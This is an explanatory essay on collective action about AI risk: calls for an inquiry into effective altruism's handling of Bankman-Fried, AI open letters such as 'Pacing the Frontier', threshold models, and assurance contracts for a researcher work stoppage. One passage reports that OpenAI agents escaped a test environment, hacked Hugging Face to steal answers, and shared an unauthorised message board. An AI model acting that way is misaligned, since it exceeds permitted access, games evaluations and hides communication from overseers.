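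Jason also suggested a way to make a limited inquiry credible. Before Mintz began, Effective Ventures could have published a list of questions, such as whether anyone at the charity had discouraged people from raising concerns about Bankman-Fried. Mintz would have promised to answer each one on a scale from "very confidently ruled out" to "almost certain". If the charity had withheld an answer, readers could have drawn their own conclusions. Short answers would have disclosed much less than a full report, but they might still have created legal risk in 2023.

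Gooen had a blunter guess, which he said was likely to be wrong. He suggested that the few people at the top of effective altruism would in effect be investigating one another, and that they did not much need the community's trust because they funded the community and it had little power over them. This fits AnonymousEAForumAccount's report that a single team at Open Philanthropy supplied 80% of CEA's budget in 2023.

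Effective Ventures paid for Mintz's work partly to prepare for possible lawsuits and partly to show the Charity Commission that it was dealing with the problem. A bankruptcy estate could sue the charity and a regulator could intervene in its affairs, but Forum readers could do neither, and they waited until October 2024 for a detailed explanation of why there would be no broader inquiry.

However, trustees have legal duties to protect a charity, so they would have put the lawsuits and the regulator first even if they cared deeply about the community's trust. Robinson's eventual explanation was also long and detailed, which would be odd from someone indifferent to what the community thought. Leaders could also have had more urgent things to deal with. Gooen mentioned the growing intensity of work on AI and CEA's search for a new director.

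### The case for doing nothing

Some people thought an investigation would not be worth the trouble. Bensinger's contact reported that many leaders believed they already knew what had happened and found it rather boring. Michael_PJ, another commenter, was satisfied with the broad picture that probably nobody had been complicit, and that various people had misjudged Bankman-Fried or ignored useful rumours about him.

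Ben West, who had studied misconduct among start-ups and large donors, argued that an investigation would mostly reveal how well rumours about Bankman-Fried had spread. He considered rumours a poor defence against fraud, since no bank would rely on its executives hearing them. Even if better gossip could have exposed FTX, he would not have trusted it to catch the next case. He thought the movement would do better to copy the controls that publicly traded companies use.

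West's opponents disputed his premises. David Mathers objected that "rumour" was a misleading word for former colleagues' accounts of dishonesty they had personally seen. Habryka agreed that rumours were a poor defence, but saw this as a reason to investigate, since he believed that the movement still relied on them and that a detailed case study might persuade people to stop. Jason thought an investigation would be least useful for the aim West had chosen, and could teach more about schemes closely resembling FTX or about how the movement handles warnings of misconduct in general.

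Robinson objected that an investigation could not achieve its aims. It would have to publish its findings to restore trust, but to learn anything new it would need sensitive information from people who risked lawsuits or public criticism by talking. Those people would probably insist on anonymity and a vague summary, so the published version would have too little detail to convince anyone who wasn't already convinced.

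These are good reasons for an organisation not to spend another $750,000, but weaker reasons to reject cheaper options. The members of the Slack group could have disclosed, without hiring anyone, what they did about the July 2022 warning. A pseudonymous user had already attempted a preliminary review alone in April 2024, dividing Bankman-Fried's history with the movement into eight stages and asking at each stage how effective altruism might have contributed to the crime. The founding of FTX's charitable foundation raised the most questions.

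### Listing a project and calling for it

Bensinger asked why there had been no investigation and wrote that Wise had been calling for one. She corrected him, saying she had listed it "as a possible project rather than calling for it exactly".

His mistake was understandable, because Wise and her colleagues had called the four projects promising and said they would like to see them. But someone who calls for an investigation can be expected to keep pressing for it, while someone who lists it leaves it to others. A reader who confuses the two will believe that a CEA employee is already pushing for the investigation from the inside and that their own help matters less.

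The reform project had already caused a similar misunderstanding. Its original name was the "EA reform taskforce". Wise came to see the name as a mistake because it made two person-months of work sound official and comprehensive. She hoped it had not crowded out other efforts.

Much of the other support was equally easy to overestimate.

| Who | View of an investigation | What they offered to do |
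|---|---|---|
| Wise, Gooen and Donald | A promising project they would like to see | Talk to anyone who wanted to run or fund it |
| Kagan | The movement needs one | Discuss her own experience, but not work on it |
| Cotton-Barratt | Relatively supportive | Probably share what he knew with an investigator |
| West | Weakly in favour of a better-known person writing up the rumours they had heard | Nothing further, having written his own account |
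| Habryka | Strongly in favour | Perhaps have Lightcone do it, if others cooperated |
| AnonymousEAForumAccount | Strongly in favour | Argue the case in public |

A simple count would find six entries in favour. None of them contains an unconditional offer to run the investigation.

### Consensus first, or one responsible person

In the comments on *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, its author, AnonymousEAForumAccount, discussed next steps with Cotton-Barratt. AnonymousEAForumAccount wanted to concentrate on persuading people that an investigation was necessary. They thought questions about funding and staffing didn't matter until people agreed on that, and that the community could settle them once enough people did.

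Cotton-Barratt thought it made sense to check whether a consensus existed, but doubted that anyone could create one. Many people would agree that an investigation would be nice to have "without it ever rising to the top of their internal importance-stack". Those closest to events would feel the least need for one, because they thought they understood what had happened. People also disagreed partly because they had different information, and an investigation was the obvious way to fix that. Consensus might therefore be possible only after an investigation, though it was supposed to come first.

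He recommended finding the people who wanted an investigation, forming an alliance, and making sure someone took responsibility for each step blocking progress. Finding a strong leader and a moderate amount of money would also show the demand was real. If a suitable person came forward, he did not expect it to be too hard to pay them or to get enough witnesses to talk. Cotton-Barratt was a potential witness too. He said he would rather give what he knew to an investigator who could decide what to publish than post it himself, and that he would wait a little to see whether one appeared.

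Jason's comments point to a weakness in this plan. He did not think an investigation was a job for anyone who wanted to do it, because reluctant witnesses usually need some pressure to cooperate. An employer can threaten to dismiss them, and a sports league can penalise their team. In effective altruism, only the major funders and organisations could apply such pressure. Some witnesses might talk only if they expected others to, because they would then want their own side heard. A lone investigator would have trouble getting the first of them to talk. Habryka was more optimistic and thought many people would see cooperation as heroic.

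An alliance does not need everyone's agreement, but by Jason's argument it would need at least one member whom witnesses could not easily ignore. A determined individual can sometimes investigate without such a member, as a 2023 investigation of the nonprofit Nonlinear showed, but that investigation covered only one small organisation.

Three weeks after the exchange, Evan Gaensbauer, who had been involved in effective altruism for over a decade, announced in the comments under Kagan's post that he would begin investigating parts of the affair himself. He was not working full-time, said he was on good terms with some of the whistleblowers, and had begun looking for funders outside the movement. He also asked for help. But the discussion was already four months old, and his comments scored 2 in the forum's voting system, compared with 357 for Kagan's post. No published findings from his investigation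 have come to light.

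## Open letters and petitions

Few people saw Gaensbauer's appeal for help, and those who did could not tell how many others would have joined him. Similarly, employees deciding whether to object to a contract often do not know how many of their colleagues share their opinion. Open letters and petitions are the usual remedy because they take little effort to sign and everyone can see how many people have signed.

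### Agreement that nobody can see

The economist Timur Kuran used the term *preference falsification* for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. An engineer who privately thinks a product launch is reckless may praise it in a meeting, and colleagues with the same doubts may then conclude that they are alone and praise it too. Kuran's best-known example, which he discussed in an article and later in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), was Eastern Europe. Communist governments there looked secure until 1989 partly because so many of their opponents pretended to support them. When pollsters later asked East Germans whether they had expected the revolution a year beforehand, 76% said it had completely surprised them.

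*Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when most members of a group hold a view but mistakenly think that most of the others don't. It can arise because people hide their views, or because they may take a general silence to mean that nobody else minds. An organiser needs to know which problem they face, because people who are afraid to speak need protection, such as anonymity, while people who have only misjudged their colleagues need to learn how many share their view.

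In a 2020 study, the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott measured a misjudgement of this kind among 500 young married men in Riyadh. In private, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average they guessed that only 63% of the others in their session would agree. The researchers told half of the men the true figure, then let every man choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. A few months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. Most of the informed men still took the gift card, so their mistake about other men's opinions was only part of what had held them back.

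It is less certain that AI researchers misjudge one another in this way. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents disagreed about whether progress should be faster or slower. The survey did not measure how many underestimated their colleagues' concern, and conference authors are a different group from the staff of AI companies.

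Someone who works on a safety team, and whose friends do too, may instead overestimate how many people in the company agree with them. A petition would reveal this too, but an organiser who collects few names can quietly drop the project, so the public hears mostly about letters that attracted support.

### Why one missing person can stop a hundred

Even people who know that others agree may not want to go first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) analyses this by giving each person a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must join in before that person does. Its main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, but a petition works the same way.

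Suppose each of a laboratory's 100 employees will sign an open letter once a certain number of colleagues have signed, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 signs first, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1. Their signature makes two, which is enough for the next person, and this continues until all 100 have signed.

If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first person still signs, but everyone else needs to see at least two signatures, so nobody follows. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, and the two groups would look almost identical in a survey. Yet everyone signs the petition in the original group, and only one person signs in the changed group. Granovetter concluded that it is unsafe to infer what people want from what a crowd does.

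The example also shows how much an organiser can achieve with a little work. In the second laboratory, two people have a threshold of 2. If the organiser persuades either of them to sign early, the count reaches two, the other one joins, and the remaining 97 follow in turn. This is a good reason to collect names privately and publish the letter with a long list of signatures, so that nobody has to be the second person to sign publicly.

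In practice, a person's threshold for signing also depends on who has already signed and what the letter asks for. Someone may be willing to join 50 colleagues in asking for a study but not in asking for a shutdown. Organisers can influence both who signs and what the letter requests.

### How organisers put a letter together

Everyone who signs an open letter has to accept the same text, so the wording affects who will sign. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which was easier for them because it contained no request. A more detailed letter gives people more reasons not to sign. Signers of a longer letter two months earlier had called for a pause of at least six months, during which laboratories would agree on protocols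 to make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A researcher who wanted a slowdown but thought no such protocols existed had a good reason not to sign, because companies could have adopted some protocols, declared the problem solved, and asked why the researcher had endorsed the plan.

A request must also be addressed to someone who can grant it. When Pi and colleagues compiled their 43 disputes over AI, they left out manifestos and scholarly critiques that made no concrete demand of an identifiable party. By that standard, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement was an opinion, because it didn't ask any particular party to do anything specific, though it may have changed the debate.

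Organisers then have to verify that the signatures are real. The 2023 pause letter initially included false signatures, including one in the name of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the organisers had to delay publishing names while they checked them. The Center for AI Safety built a system that required signers to confirm their work email addresses. Such checks slow signature collection, but an employee letter needs them because its weight comes from where the signers work.

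Procedures for verifying signatures matter even more when people can sign anonymously, because outsiders can't check the names themselves. Six of the 13 signers of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, about whistleblowing at AI companies, withheld their names. Anonymous signers take little risk, and they add to the total, which helps bring in people who will sign only once enough others have. But anonymous signers also have to trust whoever keeps the list.

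Organizers also choose the order of the names. In akrolsmir's copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" list from July 2026, the first seven people are chief scientists, other senior executives and Anthropic's chief executive, while the first anonymous signers appear hundreds of places down. Famous names attract reporters. They also reassure junior staff, since a manager can hardly punish someone for signing the same statement as the company's chief scientist.

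Senior signers can distort the signature count. Preference falsification can mean feigning support as well as hiding it, and an employee might sign a letter they doubt because their boss has signed it.

### Two earlier letters

| Letter | Request | Addressed to | Signers | Organisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | All AI laboratories, and governments if the laboratories would not act | Eventually more than 30,000, mostly outside the leading laboratories | Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit |
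| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI staff | People who said they had no affiliation with an AI company |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development | The US government | 1,324 AI company staff by 2 August | Unclear, though OpenAI helped with the wording |

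The pause letter had famous signatories, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. But most signers had no power over the laboratories, because they could not withhold anything the laboratories needed. The laboratories did not pause. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that research continued and that today's systems are substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4. Even Musk launched an AI company, xAI, within months. The letter attracted a great deal of attention, and governments became much more interested in AI safety that year. However, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just appeared, so governments might have become more interested anyway.

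The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" had more leverage because they worked for the companies they were addressing. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI for those uses. The letter had just over 200 signatures when Axios published *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) on 27 February. TechRadar reported that it soon had nearly 1,000, and that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

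The companies did not take a common position, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, but critics thought its terms gave the military too much discretion. The signers' letter may have given Altman more leverage to ask for those terms, but he had already expressed similar views in public, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed. Google employees also petitioned their own management about military work in 2018 and 2026.

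The signers had argued that the Pentagon could divide the companies only while neither knew where the other stood. That would be right if each company wanted to refuse and feared only refusing alone. But if each would rather have the contract whatever its rival does, knowing the rival's position doesn't help. This second case is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each company gains by accepting even though both would be better off if both refused. A letter can't resolve it, because that takes an enforceable agreement or some penalty for accepting.

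### "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier," a statement published on 28 July 2026, called on the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research, rather than asking any company to act alone. Its signers feared that such research could speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results.

akrolsmir's copy has 1,134 signers on the first day, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A day later the total was 1,224. By 2 August it had reached 1,324, a figure that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. So about 86% of the people who had signed by then were on the list on the first day. If one person's signature encouraged the next, it happened mainly before the launch, while the statement was circulating privately.

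The signers were a small minority of their companies' staff. Mowshowitz reproduced a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by each company's number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The last figure is probably too high, because the list includes people from other parts of Google. But LinkedIn's totals include sales and office staff, and Mowshowitz noted that far more than 4% of the best-known people in the field had signed. About nine in ten Anthropic employees didn't sign, which counts against the idea that its staff signed to please their chief executive.

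The executives who signed included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief AI scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote on the statement's website that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Few people can have doubted that Anthropic's founders worried about AI, but it was less obvious that senior people at four competing companies would sign the same sentence about slowing it down.

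It is unclear who organised the statement or how long it took them. Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards reportedly supported it. Altman told journalists that OpenAI had helped shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That makes it an unusual employee petition, because OpenAI's staff did not need courage to sign a text that their employer had helped write and then endorsed, and their signatures did not put pressure on the company.

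Robert O'Callahan, an engineer at Google, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed the statement because he agreed with it. He believed that all the signers he knew were sincere, and suspected that people who looked for hidden motives were partly afraid of what it would mean if the signers were serious.

### What the wording gained and lost

Mowshowitz admired the drafting. The signers asked for preparation and left open whether anyone should slow down now. They used the word "pace", which sounds milder than "pause" or "stop", and did not spell out how bad the worst outcomes might be. Someone could therefore sign without agreeing that the danger was extreme or that the time to act had come. Mowshowitz thought a stronger text would have lost too many signatures to be worth it.

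Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, reviewed the statement clause by clause and found most of it too soft. The statement opens with the claim that AI could create a dramatically better future, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing and began a joint statement by praising the commutes it would allow. He also worried that a politician could take "address emerging risks" to mean computer break-ins when a signer meant the end of human control. He proposed saying that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought the word "stop" would have driven many signers away.

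The signers' comments support Mowshowitz's guess. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but wanted a plan in case it was. Another OpenAI employee was proud to have signed but opposed stopping. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

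A politician can therefore treat the 1,324 signatures as good evidence that many people at the leading companies want the option of a slowdown, but not as 1,324 votes for one. Any stronger conclusion would require counting Gao and Ball separately.

Critics raised other objections as soon as the statement appeared. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said that the companies' leaders "could just stop". The signers answered both objections with the word "international", since a country or company that stopped alone would lose ground. Sinofsky's point still has some force, because the companies could have offered to stop if the others did, and the statement contained no such offer.

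### From the statement to a plan

Six weeks later, on 8 September, one of the signers announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, a much more costly step than signing. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. According to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026), he left two months before he would have received his shares.

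Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Coxon's posts had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

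In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." This went well beyond the July statement, in which he and the other signers had asked only for the means to slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace.

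On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026), companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to independent audits and accept outside evaluators working inside the company. They would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could block training or a release. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits.

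This was the first request specific enough for a legislature to debate, but it came from chief executives, and the July signers had not agreed to it. Someone who signed in July to have a plan in reserve might well oppose giving the government power to block training.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term describes an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep competitors out. A $10 million audit, for example, would be a minor expense for Anthropic but might ruin a start-up.

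Anthropic has interests at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay. If every company had to wait 90 days between models, the leader would keep its lead. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself, with Amodei deciding how, but did not object to regulation. Karpf also agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse.

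Other features of the plan fit the accusation less well. A waiting period affects the company with the most advanced model first, and a government that could block training could block Anthropic's. Because the rules would apply to companies at the frontier, they would threaten a start-up using another company's model less than a new company trying to reach the frontier, or developers who publish their models for anyone to download. A week before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had backed a letter defending that kind of publication. Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed the letter.

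O'Callahan answers the claim that the other signers were lying by expressing confidence in them, but people can sincerely propose rules that benefit themselves. The details of a bill would show more about whom it favours than anyone's motives could, especially how large a developer must be before the rules apply and who chooses and pays the evaluators.

### Whether the statement caused the shift

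The statement "Pacing the Frontier" may have prompted Amodei's September essay, which followed it by less than seven weeks, but several other events could also have done so.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its unreleased Mythos model can find long-hidden security flaws in widely used software |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
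| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked other companies |
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" appears |
| 3 September | Three state lawmakers ask AI companies for a verified agreement to pace development |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown |

Amodei was concerned before the July statement, so he is better described as one of its backers than as someone it persuaded. Axios reported that in June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a coordinated pause mechanism. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which also predates the statement, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

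The July security incident probably mattered more. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. Axios reported that Modal Labs was also hacked, and that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. In August, Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* described growing alarm as people learned that OpenAI's models had shared an unauthorised message board for months. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) identifies the hack as the motivating incident in Amodei's September essay, which warned that a more capable group of agents might take over much of the internet.

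The incident may also have prompted many of the signatures. OpenAI disclosed it a week before the statement came out, and Nolan reported widespread alarm inside the laboratories. If so, the statement and the essay are similar partly because the incident prompted both. The three lawmakers, who wrote state AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, also pointed to the behaviour of AI agents, calling reports of agents hacking companies a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

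Coxon resigned only four days before the essay appeared. His resignation could have affected when Amodei published and how strongly he argued, though Amodei would have had little time to work out a three-part plan from nothing. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, the campaigner Maxime Fournes wrote that events since the resignation had opened up the debate about as far as it was likely to go, and urged people to spend the next few days contacting journalists and politicians. Coxon had already signed the July statement with more than a thousand others. Giving up his job and shares brought him an audience that his signature had not, though people may also have read the posts because the hack had already frightened them.

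At two companies, the number of staff who signed was a poor guide to what the company's leader would do. Mowshowitz noticed that staff from SpaceX, which now owns xAI, were missing from the July list, yet Musk responded favourably to Amodei in September. Meta had 62 signers on the first day, including its chief AI scientist, but The Next Web reported that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised his rivals' talk of "doom" that same day.

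Still, the statement helped the companies' leaders endorse a slowdown within hours in September, because their own scientists had already agreed in public that one might be necessary. It also changed some outsiders' expectations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts the effects of AI, became more hopeful about how companies and governments would handle the technology, largely because of the statement. As Schulman had hoped, the statement changed what people believed about one another. These effects would be hard to separate from those of the hack, even with access to the executives' private messages.

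### What had become policy by December 2026

By early December, neither the signers' request nor Amodei's plan had become American law. The Next Web reported that Congressman Ted Lieu had linked the July statement to a bill for an AI "kill switch". Months later, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) still listed kill switches among the subjects of bills waiting in committee. A new Congress was due to convene in January.

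The president was also an obstacle. After Amodei's September essay, Trump warned that stricter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to *AI's Brake War* (Open Magazine, 2026). *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) expected that any new AI legislation would have to survive a veto from an administration that preferred light regulation. The executives who had taken up the cause also had trouble winning support. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with them, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for the November proposals outside Anthropic.

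The changes that did occur were voluntary. Anthropic adopted some of its own proposed rules and could drop them again. OpenAI interrupted its training in response to the hack. The three states' AI safety laws already existed in September, when the people who wrote them asked for an agreement between companies, so the July signers can't take credit for the laws.

Two commenters on Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether the statement would work. One thought that employee letters succeed when they put pressure on the employer, as in November 2023, when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return as chief executive. This commenter argued that a government doesn't depend on AI researchers in the same way, and compared the signers to the physicists who had built nuclear weapons but had little political influence when they opposed them. The other, who sometimes spoke to policymakers, had found such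 letters very useful, because politicians know that they can't judge the technology themselves and a credible public warning helps them justify acting.

Both could be right, since political cover helps only a politician who already wants to act. Such a politician had plenty of public support. Newsweek cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. As with the July statement, the agreement is broad because it commits people to so little.

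The request is so mild that it is also hard to judge whether the government has refused it. In 2023 it was clear after six months that the laboratories had not paused. The request to "support an international effort" has no deadline, budget or responsible agency, so an administration could claim to have granted it by sending officials to a meeting. Asking a named agency to fund, by a fixed date, research on verifying a slowdown would have been almost as moderate and much easier to check.

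## Conditional pledges and threats to resign

Most people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" gave up very little, while Coxon gave up a job and shares by leaving Anthropic on his own. A conditional pledge falls between the two. People offer to make a significant sacrifice, but only if enough others make it with them.

### How an assurance contract works

The formal version of such an offer is an assurance contract. Suppose an organiser wants 21 of the 200 employees in the earlier example to share the 100 hours of work that would get their company's safety tests published.

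1. Each volunteer pledges just under five hours of work.
2. The pledges bind only if at least 21 people make them.
3. The organiser counts the pledges on a fixed date, such as the last day of the month.
4. If only 20 people have pledged by then, nobody owes anything.

In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok shows what such a contract changes, using the example of a town that will stay dry in a flood only if enough people help build a dike. The table gives the value of each outcome to one resident. Its last two rows add a bonus of 10, a figure chosen here for illustration.

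| Rules | The resident's choice | Too few others help | Enough others help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | Help | −100 | 900 |
| | Stay at home | 0 | 950 |
| Assurance contract | Pledge | 0 | 900 |
| | Don't pledge | 0 | 950 |
| Contract that needs everyone | Pledge | 0 | 900 |
| | Don't pledge | 0 | 0 |
| Contract that needs everyone, with a bonus | Pledge | 10 | 900 |
| | Don't pledge | 0 | 0 |

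An ordinary assurance contract removes the −100 payoff, so nobody risks working alone on a dike that won't hold. But a resident who expects enough others to pledge still does better by staying home (950 rather than 900), and if everyone reasons this way, too few people pledge and the town floods.

The mayor can remove that temptation by announcing that work will start only if every resident pledges. Nobody can then free ride, but pessimism can still stop the project. A resident who expects somebody else to refuse has no reason to pledge, and has a reason not to if pledging takes any effort, such as a walk to the town hall. Everyone pledging and nobody pledging are then both stable outcomes.

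### Paying people when the pledge fails

Tabarrok's solution is the *dominant assurance contract*, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who pledged if the threshold is missed. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which each person would pay $80 towards something worth $100 to them. If all the others pledge, a person who joins them gains $20. If anyone else refuses, those who pledged get the bonus and those who didn't get nothing.

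Pledging is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning the best choice whatever other people do. This holds when the contract needs every person's pledge, each person values the result at more than they would pay for it, and the bonus is greater than zero. The bonus can be tiny, and in theory the organiser never has to pay it.

If the contract needs only some of the group, pledging is no longer the dominant strategy, because a person who expects enough others to pledge can benefit without pledging. Suppose it needs K pledges from N people. If people don't choose at random, the only stable outcomes are those in which exactly K people pledge. The bonus rules out the outcome in which nobody pledges, because any one person could then collect it by pledging. So the project should go ahead, but the theory doesn't determine who will pledge. In the safety-test example, any 21 of the 200 employees could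 end up doing the work.

People who can't settle that question may in effect choose at random, as in Diekmann's game. Suppose three colleagues each value a change at $100, and it will happen if any two of them pledge $80. If pledgers get a $20 bonus when the change fails, anyone who pledges gains $20 either way, since success is worth $100 minus the $80 pledged. Anyone who doesn't pledge gains $100 only if both of the others do, which has probability p² when each pledges with probability p. The two choices are equally good when p is about 45%, and the change then happens 42% of the time. Without the bonus, the same reasoning gives a p of one in three and a success rate of 26%, so the bonus helps considerably, though the three still fail more often than they succeed.

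A bonus can also attract pledges from people who don't think the result is worth its price but expect the total to fall short, so that they can collect the bonus. Organisers also have to guess how much people value the result. When Tabarrok let people's valuations vary evenly between zero and a maximum, the organiser's most profitable contract succeeded only about half the time, compared with over 99% of the time when the valuations of 100 people clustered around the same average. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a LessWrong post, concludes that such contracts usually can't raise much money, because it is hard to identify many people who all value something above a known minimum.

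### Laboratory tests of refund bonuses

Bonuses have worked fairly well in experiments. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (2021), Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas put Purdue University students into groups of ten and gave each group two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately knew what the project was worth to them, and received that amount if it went ahead, whether or not they had contributed.

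| Terms if the project failed | Share of projects funded |
|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% |
| Refund plus a 20% bonus | 60.5% |
| Refund plus a 20% bonus on contributions from the first minute | 67.0% |

The difference between the two bonus schemes could be due to chance, but the early bonus cost less. Without bonuses, groups that began slowly rarely recovered, because students who saw little cooperation in the first minute were less likely to contribute in the second. The early bonus raised the average halfway total to 234 of the 300 needed, compared with 164 without a bonus.

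A newer experiment by the same three economists is closer to a staff pledge, because those who hold out can earn more than those who sign. Each participant owned an asset, and a buyer completed the purchase only if enough owners agreed to sell. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports that by the second half of the sessions, bonuses increased sales by 35% and nearly doubled how often enough owners agreed.

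The crowdfunding experiment had favourable conditions. The projects were worth about twice their cost on average, the students earned around $26 each, and the organiser could hold the money until the deadline. Nobody can hold a resignation in the same way, and a court would be very unlikely to force someone to quit because they had promised to. A failed pledge can also hurt the people who signed it if their employer finds out who they are. A bonus large enough to cover that risk would attract people who had no intention of leaving.

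### The proposal for a conditional work stoppage

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, proposed an assurance contract for AI researchers. Each would promise to stop advancing AI models for a set number of months if a set number of employees at every frontier company made the same promise. To keep the promise, they could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. The post left both numbers open and suggested including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek.

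The plan began with a survey asking whether researchers would sign any version of the pledge. If enough said yes, a website would collect their real names and verify where they worked. It would publish a running total for each company under a label such as "Org. A", and reveal the names only if every company reached the threshold. The totals would let people prepare for a stoppage. They might influence governments even if the stoppage never happened, because a promise to make a personal sacrifice is stronger evidence of concern than a signature on a letter.

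The author had no complete solution for verification and doubted that anyone could confirm a work email address without some risk. Someone who signed could also lose their job when the stoppage began. In the United States, a dismissed employee on an H-1B visa has 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers in China might face consequences beyond unemployment. The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone willing to take it on.

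One commenter said that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The commenter also estimated that the companies they trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need the cooperation of xAI's staff. The author replied that most people thought companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that the opportunity might be closing.

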